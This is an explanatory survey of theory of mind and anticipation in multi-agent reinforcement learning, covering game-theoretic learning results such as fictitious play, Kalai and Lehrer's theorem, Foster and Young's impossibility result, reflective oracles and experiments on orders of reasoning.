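# Theory of mind and anticipation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

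## What it means for a learning agent to anticipate another

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents might be poker programs, simulated cooks in one kitchen or cars at a junction. Each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, so an agent may gain by predicting its co-players (the other agents, whether opponents or partners). Anticipation means choosing an action based on such a prediction. In people, the underlying skill is called theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour.

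### The formal setting

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed, to collect more reward in the long run. The agent has to find the right action by trial and error because no teacher supplies it.

The standard model for several agents is the partially observable stochastic game. At each moment the environment is in some state *s*. Each agent *i* receives an observation, which may show only part of the state, and picks an action *aᵢ*. The agents' actions together form the joint action *a*. The state and joint action determine each agent's reward *Rᵢ*(*s*, *a*) and the probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of each possible next state *s′*. Every agent then receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats. For example,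 if two foragers move around a grid, the state includes the position of everything on the grid, but each forager sees only the squares nearby.

Several familiar models are special cases. If every agent sees the full state and everyone's past actions, the model is a stochastic game. If there is also only one state, it is a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. Rewards may sum to zero, as in poker, be identical for all agents, as in a team, or fall anywhere in between. A learning agent usually starts without knowing how the state changes or what the others are rewarded for.

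An agent's best policy depends on its co-players' policies. A best response is a policy that earns the most expected reward against those policies. If *Uᵢ* is agent *i*'s expected total reward and *π₋ᵢ* denotes its co-players' policies, then *πᵢ* is a best response when *Uᵢ*(*πᵢ*, *π₋ᵢ*) ≥ *Uᵢ*(*π*, *π₋ᵢ*) for every alternative *π*. In a Nash equilibrium, each policy is a best response to all the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

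In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one face of a coin. The matcher wins if the faces are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each cell gives the row player's reward first.

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matcher shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Matcher shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose the mismatcher shows heads 70% of the time. A matcher who knows this shows heads every round and earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 a round on average. A matcher who flips a fair coin averages 0, but does so against any mismatcher, including one who has worked out the matcher's habits. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to flip fair coins.

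In the prisoner's dilemma the players' interests conflict only in part.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, even though both players would earn more if both cooperated (3 each instead of 1). Repetition changes the problem because each player can react to the other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

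### When the co-players learn too

Suppose that the co-players' policies never change and that everyone sees the full state. Agent *i* can then average over what the others do, and what remains is a single-agent problem with the transition probabilities

*Tᵢ*(*s′* | *s*, *aᵢ*) = Σ *π₋ᵢ*(*a₋ᵢ* | *s*) · *T*(*s′* | *s*, *aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*),

where the sum runs over the co-players' possible actions *a₋ᵢ*. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, use this reduction as a building block, and ordinary single-agent learning can solve the problem that results. But the co-players' policies sit inside the formula. If they learn, the probabilities drift, and the same action in the same state has different consequences later on. The environment is then non-stationary. For Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in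 Multiagent Environments*, this is the key difficulty of the field: the target of learning moves, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms lapse.

They illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma. A co-player cooperates at random a quarter of the time. With the payoffs above, defection earns an average of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 a round and cooperation earns 0.75, so the agent learns to always defect. The co-player then switches to tit-for-tat. Constant defection now earns 1 a round, while switching to cooperation would earn 0 in the first round and 3 in each round after that.

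An agent can treat its co-players as part of the environment, either ignoring changes in their behavior or giving recent experience more weight, or it can build an agent model, a component that predicts a co-player's actions, goals, beliefs or learning. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms into five groups on this basis: ignore, forget, respond to a type of opponent assumed in advance, learn a model of the opponent, and reason about an opponent that is also reasoning about the agent. They reserve the term "theory of mind" for the last group, but in its older, broader sense the term also covers predicting an agent's actions from its goal.

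Modelling another agent is not always the better choice because, as *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) points out, an agent that optimises against an inaccurate model may leave itself open to exploitation. Some methods therefore include a parameter that adjusts the agent's behaviour between fully trusting the model and following a safe policy, such as flipping a fair coin. Changing behaviour is especially hard to model because little constrains what another agent may do next, and theorems on repeated games show limits to how well two learners can predict each other.

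### What there is to predict

Albrecht and Stone define an agent model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent. The simplest prediction is the other agent's next action. For example, an observer who has often seen Bob go left and then up while crossing a park can predict his next turn just from how often he has made those moves.

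*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) contrasts Bob's habit of turning left with his goal of getting ice cream. Someone who attributes that goal to him can predict his route through a park he has never entered, where a count of his past left turns doesn't help. This is the main argument for predicting goals, but it requires assuming that Bob pursues his goals more or less sensibly.

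Another agent's belief matters for predicting its actions when the belief is false. If the ice-cream van moved while Bob was looking away, he will head for the old spot, and an observer who knows only his goal and the van's true position would not predict this.

Predicting Bob's next learning step means predicting how his policy will change with experience. If he queued for twenty minutes at noon today, he will probably come earlier tomorrow. In matching pennies, a mismatcher who shows heads 70% of the time against a matcher who always shows heads loses an average of 0.4 a round, and any learner that follows its own reward will shift towards tails. A matcher who predicts only the mismatcher's next action expects to keep winning 0.4 a round, while one who also predicts the learning step expects that gain to disappear.

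Zhu and colleagues translate psychological terms into game theory. A goal becomes a reward function, an intention becomes a policy, and a belief becomes private information from which an agent infers the others' current policies. So "belief" in this literature can mean a belief about the world, such as where a van is, or a belief about another player.

### Explicit models and memory

An explicit agent model is a separate component whose output feeds the agent's decisions. Researchers can inspect it, check its predictions against what the co-player did, and connect it to a different planner. Albrecht and Stone contrast this with implicit modelling, in which the agent makes no explicit prediction but other parts of it encode how the co-player behaves. For example, a policy with memory can adapt to a co-player without a dedicated module if its hidden state, the vector of numbers that a recurrent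 neural network carries from step to step, changes with the co-player's behaviour.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for partner modelling in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make and deliver soup. They trained a recurrent agent on task reward alone, with partners who differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. The agent could assign its partner to either job. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state, which serves as its memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent watched its partner work. It rose much less for agents that had trained with the same variety of partners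 but could not assign the jobs. Those agents' hidden states held even less information about the partner than the hidden state of an agent trained with only one partner.

A probe can show that information is present in an agent's memory, but not that the policy uses it. The researchers found better evidence of use when, halfway through an episode, they replaced a partner who was fast at preparing with one who was fast at serving. The agent moved the new partner mostly to serving, and the rate of soup production recovered. In a harder version, the agent could perceive only its own square and what it was carrying, and partners differed in how often they acted at random. Agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups an episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. None of the comparison agents had an explicit model of its partner,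 so the experiment does not show whether agents with one would do better.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" comes from primatology. Premack and Woodruff (1978) said that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and inferring them yields predictions about behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of four problems in which a man struggled to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one showing a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem.

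Premack and Woodruff interpreted this to mean that Sarah understood what the man wanted and knew, but conceded that this experiment could not rule out other explanations. She might have completed a familiar sequence of events from memory, or picked what she would have done herself. The same problem arises whenever the other individual's beliefs match reality, because an observer can then predict their behavior well from reality alone.

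False beliefs remove that shortcut. Wimmer and Perner built a test for children around this idea in 1983, and *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it into what is now called the Sally-Anne test. A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne, another doll, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, even though the marble is now in the box. Two control questions (where is the marble really, and where was it in the beginning?) rule out inattention and poor memory.

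Every child answered the control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed and pointed to the marble's real location. Since all the children knew where the marble was, Baron-Cohen and colleagues attributed the difference to the ability to represent what Sally believed. In 2018, researchers gave a version of the test to a neural network.

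### Orders of theory of mind

Attributions of mental states can nest, as in Premack and Woodruff's example, "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win". They remarked that about four such steps make people uncomfortable. The order of theory of mind is the depth of the nesting. An order-0 agent does not model the other's reasoning, though it may keep statistics on the other's actions. An order-1 agent models an order-0 agent, and an order-2 agent models an order-1 agent. Level-k reasoning, from behavioural game theory, is a closely related scheme.

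Suppose an order-0 matcher counts its opponent's past plays and bets on the more frequent face, a method known as fictitious play. It has shown heads for 100 rounds while its opponent showed 70 heads and 30 tails, so it is 40 points up. An order-1 mismatcher then takes over the other seat, runs the same count, predicts that the matcher will show heads, and shows tails. The matcher keeps showing heads for the 40 rounds it takes the tails to draw level, and loses all 40 points. An order-2 matcher would have predicted the tails and shown tails too. But against a mismatcher that shows heads 70% of the time out of habit, the order-2 matcher would lose an average of 0.4 points a round, because it wrongly expects tails and shows tails too.

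The recursion needs a base case, so Zhu and colleagues have order-0 agents act at random or follow a simple rule. Each higher order then best-responds either to the order just below it or to a weighted mixture of all lower orders. Every added order means another single-agent problem to solve. Albrecht and Stone note that each agent in this scheme assumes it reasons more deeply than the other, an assumption that cannot be true for both when two agents model each other this way.

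### Accurate predictions and better outcomes

Accurate prediction and better outcomes are separate findings, since the two small games show that an agent can predict another player accurately without earning more. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, perfect foresight of the other player's move changes nothing, because defection is best either way. A matcher who knows that the mismatcher is flipping a fair coin has a perfect model and still earns 0 on average. When the mismatcher shows heads 70% of the time, a matcher who learns this and also shows heads 70% of the time averages 0.16 a round, whereas always showing heads would average 0.4. Improving an estimate from 60% to the true 70% does not raise the matcher's earnings, because heads is the best response to both.

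Reward can also rise without prediction. A matcher that just repeats whichever face has earned the most reward will settle on heads and receive the same 0.4.

A study of anticipation needs to measure both how well the agent predicts what its co-player does next and how much reward the agent earns compared with an otherwise identical agent without those predictions. The Sally-Anne test measures only prediction, since the child gains nothing by knowing where Sally will look.

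## What theory says about predicting players who are also learning

### Fixed co-players and committed ones

If co-players never change their policies, a better forecast cannot lower the best expected reward an agent can achieve. The single-agent problem that remains, as Zhu and colleagues point out, always has an optimal policy with one definite action for each state, so the agent never needs to randomise. Extra information about the co-players can only help, because the agent can always ignore it. If *z* is the information and *R*(*a*) the reward for action *a*, then

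E*z*[ max*a* E[*R*(*a*) | *z*] ] ≥ max*a* E[*R*(*a*)].

Suppose a matcher in matching pennies thinks the mismatcher is equally likely to be showing heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Heads and tails then both earn the matcher an average of 0. Once it learns which frequency is correct, it can earn an average of 0.4 a round.

"Better" here means more informative, not numerically closer. If the mismatcher shows heads 51% of the time, a forecast of 90% leads the matcher to show heads and gain 0.02 a round. A forecast of 49% is much closer to the truth but leads the matcher to show tails and lose 0.02.

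The guarantee fails when co-players choose their policies knowing that the agent will respond to them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can foresee the other's move, then in one Nash equilibrium each swerves half the time and averages 2. Bob gains nothing by always going straight, because against this Ann he averages 2 whichever move he makes. Now suppose Ann can forecast Bob's move perfectly, and Bob knows it. Bob commits to going straight, and Ann foresees this and swerves. He earns 4 and she earns 1, which is 1 less per round than she averaged without the forecast.

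Ann still chooses correctly given what Bob does, because she would average 0.5 if she kept swerving only half the time against a committed Bob. She loses because her responsiveness made it worthwhile for him to commit. Something similar happened with trained networks in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, where Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) froze an agent that adapts to its opponent during a repeated prisoner's dilemma and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first.

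### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a method for solving games. Two players meet repeatedly, and each follows the same loop:

1. Count how often the opponent has chosen each action *b* so far. Call the count *c*(*b*).
2. After *t* rounds, forecast that the opponent will choose *b* with probability *q*(*b*) = *c*(*b*)/*t*.
3. Play the action *a* that maximises Σ *q*(*b*) · *R*(*a*, *b*), summing over the opponent's actions.
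4. Observe the opponent's action, add one to its count and repeat.

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the frequencies with which the players choose their actions approach a Nash equilibrium. But the players' round-by-round forecasts can stay poor. If both players in matching pennies start with heads and repeat their last move whenever the counts tie, the matcher shows heads for 3 rounds, tails for 10, heads for 18 and tails for 26, and every later run is 8 rounds longer than the one before. Each run makes up a smaller share of the history than the last, so the overall frequency of heads tends to 50%. However, just before round 14, the mismatcher has seen 3 heads in 13 rounds and forecasts heads with probability 23%, and the matcher then shows heads for the next 18 rounds.

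Foster and Young (2001) also note in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that an outside observer may see average behaviour that matches an equilibrium even if the players never play equilibrium strategies or learn to predict each other.

Outside zero-sum games, even the players' average play may not settle. In one version of Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example, each player picks A, B or C. The row player scores 1 for matching the column player, and the column player scores 1 for picking the next letter along (B against A, C against B, A against C). All other scores are 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probabilities and score an average of 1/3 each.

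Under fictitious play, if both players start with A, the column player moves to B, the row player follows, the column player moves on to C, and the cycle continues. The row player's runs on a single action last 3, 11, 31 and 73 rounds. Because the runs grow geometrically, the latest one always makes up a large share of the history, and the action frequencies never converge. One of the players scores in every round, so their combined score is 1 a round, higher than the 2/3 they would get at the equilibrium.

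### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Fictitious play assumes that the opponent draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, which is a poor model of an opponent that is also learning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players that can hold much richer beliefs. Each player knows its own rewards and sees every past action. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies that the opponent might follow for the whole repeated game. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing the next action after any history, so a learning algorithm counts as one strategy. The player updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them.

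A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives any positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict future play. For any ε > 0, they also eventually play almost as they would in some approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

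The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian forecast averages over hypotheses. If the true strategy has prior weight *w*, the forecast gives every possible history at least *w* times its true probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states that the expected forecasting error, summed over all rounds, is therefore at most −log *w*. Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. For *w* = 1/1000, the total is at most about 6.9, however long the game lasts. The bound holds even if the opponent's behaviour keeps changing, because the hypothesis describes how that behaviour changes.

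Players who best-respond to accurate forecasts are nearly in a Nash equilibrium, except that they may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in repeated games where players see each other's actions, play is almost the same as in some Nash equilibrium despite these errors.

Players who predict each other perfectly may still reach a bad equilibrium. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player's beliefs cover only strategies that cooperate until some round *t*, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Each player has a best response among these strategies, so the two players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever, which earns each of them 3 a round, or both defecting from some round onwards, which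 earns each of them 1 a round from then on.

### Why the grain of truth is hard to supply

Adding tit-for-tat to that family breaks the grain of truth, because the best response to the larger family is not in it. Meulemans and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a loop. If player 1's best response is missing from the set of strategies that player 2 considers possible, player 2 can add it. But this changes player 2's forecasts and hence its own best response, which may now be missing from player 1's set. If player 1 adds that, player 1's best response changes too. To escape the loop, the players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to itself.

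Foster and Young show how easily a reasonable prior fails. In their example, each player in a version of matching pennies believes that the other flips a coin of unknown bias, and considers every bias possible. In almost every round, one face looks at least slightly better, so each player shows that face with certainty. Neither player is therefore flipping a coin, and both priors give the opponent's actual strategy no weight.

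John Nachbar proved in 1997 that the trouble extends well beyond this prior. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate the result, no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions in games like matching pennies:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the set also contains simple variants of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
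- **Purity:** for each randomising strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

The proof constructs an opponent that always does the opposite of what the player needs. Suppose the matcher's nearly best response is a deterministic strategy *s*. By symmetry, the mismatcher's options include a strategy *s′* that computes which face *s* will show and shows the other. By learnability, the matcher comes to predict *s′*, and because *s′* is deterministic, the matcher could then win every round. But *s* loses to *s′* every round, so it is not a nearly best response. If *s* randomises, purity provides a deterministic strategy close enough to *s* for a similar argument to apply.

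### Foster and Young's impossibility result

Nachbar's argument depends on which strategies the players consider possible. Foster and Young instead made the payoffs uncertain, and put no restriction on beliefs, learning rules or how far ahead the players plan.

In their example, the winner of each round of matching pennies receives an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which faces the coins show. Each player knows its own tastes but not the other's. In the formal model, a small random number from a continuous distribution shifts each payoff once, before play begins. Each player sees only its own payoffs, and the game repeats forever.

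The argument is easiest for players who care only about the current round:

1. If B likes heads even slightly better than tails, B shows heads for certain.
2. If A forecasts well, A expects heads and also picks one face for certain.
3. No pair of certain choices works for both players, because one of them would always rather switch. If both forecast well, then, at least one must be randomising.
4. A rational player randomises only when both faces have exactly the same expected reward.

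Suppose B forecasts that A will show heads with probability 0.127. For B to be indifferent, B's tastes would have to satisfy

0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake).

B's forecast depends on B's initial beliefs and the history so far. It cannot depend on B's tastes, because A doesn't know them and cannot act on them. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so there are only finitely many such equations, and tastes drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy any of them with probability zero. So at least one player forecasts badly in every round.

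James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extended the conclusion to players who plan ahead. With probability one, play does not approach a Nash equilibrium and some player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of its forecasts does not go to zero. In the preprint, they claim that this failure occurs in almost every period, while in the published version they claim that forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. Young later called the result an uncertainty principle for strategic interactions in *The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning*.

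The theorem is about forecasts and does not imply that poor forecasters earn less, because in ordinary matching pennies they can still choose heads or tails by flipping a fair coin.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues looked for a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. This is difficult because a program can take a prediction of its own output as input and then output the opposite, so no definite prediction of that program can be right.

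Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does program *T*, given input *x*, output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The program *T* may also query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. When the contrary program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, the oracle answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability one half, so the rules allow the random answer.

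The set of strategies that a program can compute with such an oracle includes all ordinary computable strategies and the best responses of Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole set. Wyeth and colleagues explain how this avoids the earlier obstacles. The set violates Nachbar's purity condition because some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart in it. Foster and Young's argument requires shifting payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, which this construction doesn't allow. The oracle can also handle programs that never halt in a way that makes the values of two actions exactly equal, so a rational player can randomise.

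The 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, also filled this gap by proving that Bayesian players with these beliefs converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable repeated game that they know. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round come close to flipping fair coins.

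If the players do not know the game, accurate predictions may not be enough for them to play well. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher averages 2/3 per round and the mismatcher 1/3. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but each starts out nearly certain that any departure from its own pattern will bring zero reward forever. Each correctly predicts what it will see, but neither tries anything else, so neither finds out that this belief is wrong.

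Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This makes it explore more. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, they converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game, whether or not they know the game beforehand.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, but it cannot determine when a guess is close enough. The results show that mutual prediction among very general learners is logically consistent, but not how a practical agent could achieve it.

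### Agents that predict themselves

The players discussed so far form beliefs about everything except their own behaviour. In Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (MUPI), a framework Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2025, an embedded agent also forms beliefs about its own behaviour. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including the agent's own actions and everyone else's. The agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will choose.

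When two copies of one program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard analysis says that both defect and earn 1 each. An embedded agent that expects its copy to do whatever it does compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given that it takes that action. In causal decision theory, the agent treats the other player's action as fixed, so it defects. People who accept causal decision theory will therefore reject this route to cooperation, however accurate the agent's predictions are.

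Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium as one in which each policy is a best response when the agent takes into account how the other policies would differ if it acted differently. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that in repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent best-responds to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them.

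In one of their examples, two identical agents who care only about the current round play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each gives prior probability *α* to the other being its copy and 1 − *α* to the other having an independently drawn policy. Let *m* be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. The agents defect until

*α* > *m*/(1 + *m*),

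and cooperate forever after. Rearranged, this says that they switch once their shared history makes "copy" more likely than "independent". With *α* = 0.2, they switch when *m* falls below 0.25. But if policies that never stop defecting against a defector hold a quarter of the prior weight or more, the agents defect forever. Their forecasts become accurate in both cases, so the choice of prior decides whether accurate forecasts come with cooperation or defection.

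An agent that treats its own behaviour as linked to that of others predicts at least as well, averaged over its own prior, as one that treats them separately. It can still do worse against a particular opponent. For example, if it mistakes an unrelated player who always defects for a copy of itself and cooperates, it earns 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting.

To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues adapted reflective oracles and also built an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, an idealised predictor that can reason consistently about agents that use the same predictor. They describe these agents as having infinite-order theory of mind because their predictions of one another are consistent at every depth. Unlike reflective oracles, which allow different priors and unlimited planning, the inductor requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many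 steps ahead they can plan.

### Looking one gradient step ahead

Practical learning agents usually change their policies in small steps along the gradient, the direction that raises their reward fastest. In 2010 Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser proposed policy prediction, in which an agent estimates the opponent's next gradient step and responds to the policy that step would produce.

Matching pennies shows the effect. Let the matcher, player 1, show heads with probability 1/2 + *x*, and the mismatcher, player 2, with probability 1/2 + *y*. Player 1's expected reward is 4*xy*. The factor of 4 only rescales the steps, so let player 1 maximise *xy* and player 2 minimise it. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary gradient learning gives

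*x′* = *x* + 0.1*y*,  *y′* = *y* − 0.1*x*.

Squaring *x′* and *y′* and adding the results gives *x′*² + *y′*² = (1 + 0.1²)(*x*² + *y*²). The squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 every round, so the players spiral outwards.

Now let each player look ahead by 0.1. Player 1 expects *y* to become *y* − 0.1*x*, and player 2 expects *x* to become *x* + 0.1*y*. They respond to these predicted values:

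*x′* = *x* + 0.1(*y* − 0.1*x*) = 0.99*x* + 0.1*y*

*y′* = *y* − 0.1(*x* + 0.1*y*) = 0.99*y* − 0.1*x*

The factor is now 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, and the players spiral inwards. Starting 0.3 from equilibrium, ordinary learners are 0.49 away after 100 rounds, and learners who look ahead are 0.18 away. Each player's prediction is slightly wrong, because the player assumes an ordinary step from an opponent who is also looking ahead, but it is accurate enough to move the players towards equilibrium instead of away from it.

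If only player 1 looks ahead, the policies circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance. When the policies start at *x* = 0.3 and *y* = 0, player 1 averages about 0.009 a round at player 2's expense. If both players look ahead, this advantage disappears as their policies approach 50/50 play and their average rewards approach 0.

Zhang and Lesser proved that in two-player games where each player has two actions, the players' policies converge to a Nash equilibrium if both use policy prediction with very small steps. The method requires each player to know the opponent's current policy and payoffs. LOLA, a method from 2018, goes further by differentiating through the opponent's update, so the agent also accounts for how its own policy affects that update.

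### Where deep learning agents depart from the theorems

Deep learning agents, whose policies are large neural networks, break at least one assumption behind each of these results.

| Result | Main assumptions | What changes with deep learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better forecasts cannot hurt | Co-players' policies are fixed and do not depend on the agent's abilities | Co-players often train at the same time |
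| Robinson on fictitious play | Two players, zero-sum, finitely many actions, exact best responses | Best responses are approximate, and many tasks are not zero-sum |
| Kalai and Lehrer | Repeated game, visible actions, exact Bayesian updating, a grain of truth | Agents often see only part of the state and have no explicit prior |
| Foster and Young | Exact reward maximisation, private payoffs from a continuous distribution | Policies can randomise without exact indifference |
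| Leike and colleagues; Wyeth and colleagues | A reflective oracle | Computation is finite |
| Meulemans and colleagues | A grain of truth, exact Bayesian updating, an idealised predictor | Networks only approximate such prediction |
| Zhang and Lesser | Two actions each, known payoffs and current policies | Co-players' networks and payoffs are usually private, and gradients are noisy |

Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion is weaker when agents observe only part of the game, even if they are perfect Bayesians. In a repeated game, each player knows the reward for every combination of actions. In a general partially observable stochastic game, an agent must also learn the rewards, and it may never correct a false belief about an action it avoids. Its policy can then be a best response to its own beliefs but earn far less reward than another policy would.

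An exact Bayesian agent also updates on one unbroken history, whereas developers usually train networks on batches of separate episodes. Weis and colleagues note that standard deep reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, but learning co-players make it non-stationary. Building an explicit predictor does not by itself solve this problem. Meulemans and colleagues warn that a network fitted too closely to its recent past may fail once the co-players change. It is not yet known whether ordinary training can reliably approximate the Bayesian ideal.

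The impossibility result also applies less strongly to many neural policies. Foster and Young's argument relies on players choosing an action with certainty even when they only slightly prefer it, and many neural policies respond more smoothly. In a method that Weis and colleagues based on MUPI, a network predicts both the agent's own next action and what the agent will observe. The agent then multiplies each action's predicted probability by exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the action's estimated future reward and *β* sets how strongly reward counts, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two actions have equal predicted probabilities and nearly equal values of *Q*, a moderate *β* keeps them almost equally likely, and a co-player could in principle learn to predict those probabilities.

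## How many levels of reasoning about reasoning pay off: negotiation and coordination experiments

An agent that reasons about another agent's reasoning has to stop at some depth. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory avoid this only because they are given an idealised predictor. For agents that people can build, the useful depth depends on how much reward each further order of theory of mind brings. Researchers can measure this in simulations where agents that differ only in their order play against each other.

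### How an order-*k* agent forms its beliefs

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) built agents that keep a separate set of beliefs for each order of theory of mind. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an order-0 agent tracks how often its opponent plays each option, giving recent rounds more weight. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the agent expects rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, it plays paper, which scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, compared with −0.1 for rock and −0.2 for scissors.

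An order-1 agent keeps these beliefs and also tracks its own past play, as an order-0 opponent would, to work out what it would do in the opponent's place. Suppose the agent's past play would lead the opponent to expect rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1. The opponent's best reply is then paper, with an expected payoff of 0.3, so the agent predicts paper.

Its order-0 beliefs still make rock the most likely move. The agent combines these beliefs with its order-1 prediction using a confidence *c*₁ between 0 and 1. It assigns probability *c*₁ to the order-1 prediction and divides the rest according to its order-0 beliefs. With *c*₁ = 0.9, the probability of paper is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.93, so the agent plays scissors.

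After each round, the agent adjusts its confidence at a learning speed *λ*:

*c*₁ becomes (1 − *λ*)*c*₁ + *λ* if the order-1 prediction was right, and (1 − *λ*)*c*₁ if it was wrong.

With *λ* = 0.6, a correct prediction raises 0.9 to 0.96 and a wrong one cuts it to 0.36.

An order-2 agent also predicts what an order-1 opponent would do and has a separate confidence, *c*₂, in that prediction. Higher orders continue the pattern. Confidence in a higher order rises only if its prediction was right and the predictions from lower orders of theory of mind were wrong. All confidences start at zero, so every agent begins by playing like an order-0 agent. An agent's order is therefore the highest order it can use, and an order-2 agent can behave like an order-1 or order-0 agent if that predicts its opponent better.

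### Small gains beyond order 2 in competitive games

De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent with an opponent one order lower in 20-round games of rock-paper-scissors, across the range of learning speeds. An order-1 agent beat an order-0 agent on average whenever its own learning speed was above 0.1, and won almost every round if both learned quickly. Order-2 agents beat order-1 agents by a slightly smaller margin.

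Order-3 agents had only a small lead over order-2 agents. They averaged more than 0.5 a round only against an opponent that never learned, and a fast-learning order-3 agent lost to slow-learning order-2 opponents. Order-4 agents had no advantage over order-3 agents, and whichever agent learned faster tended to win.

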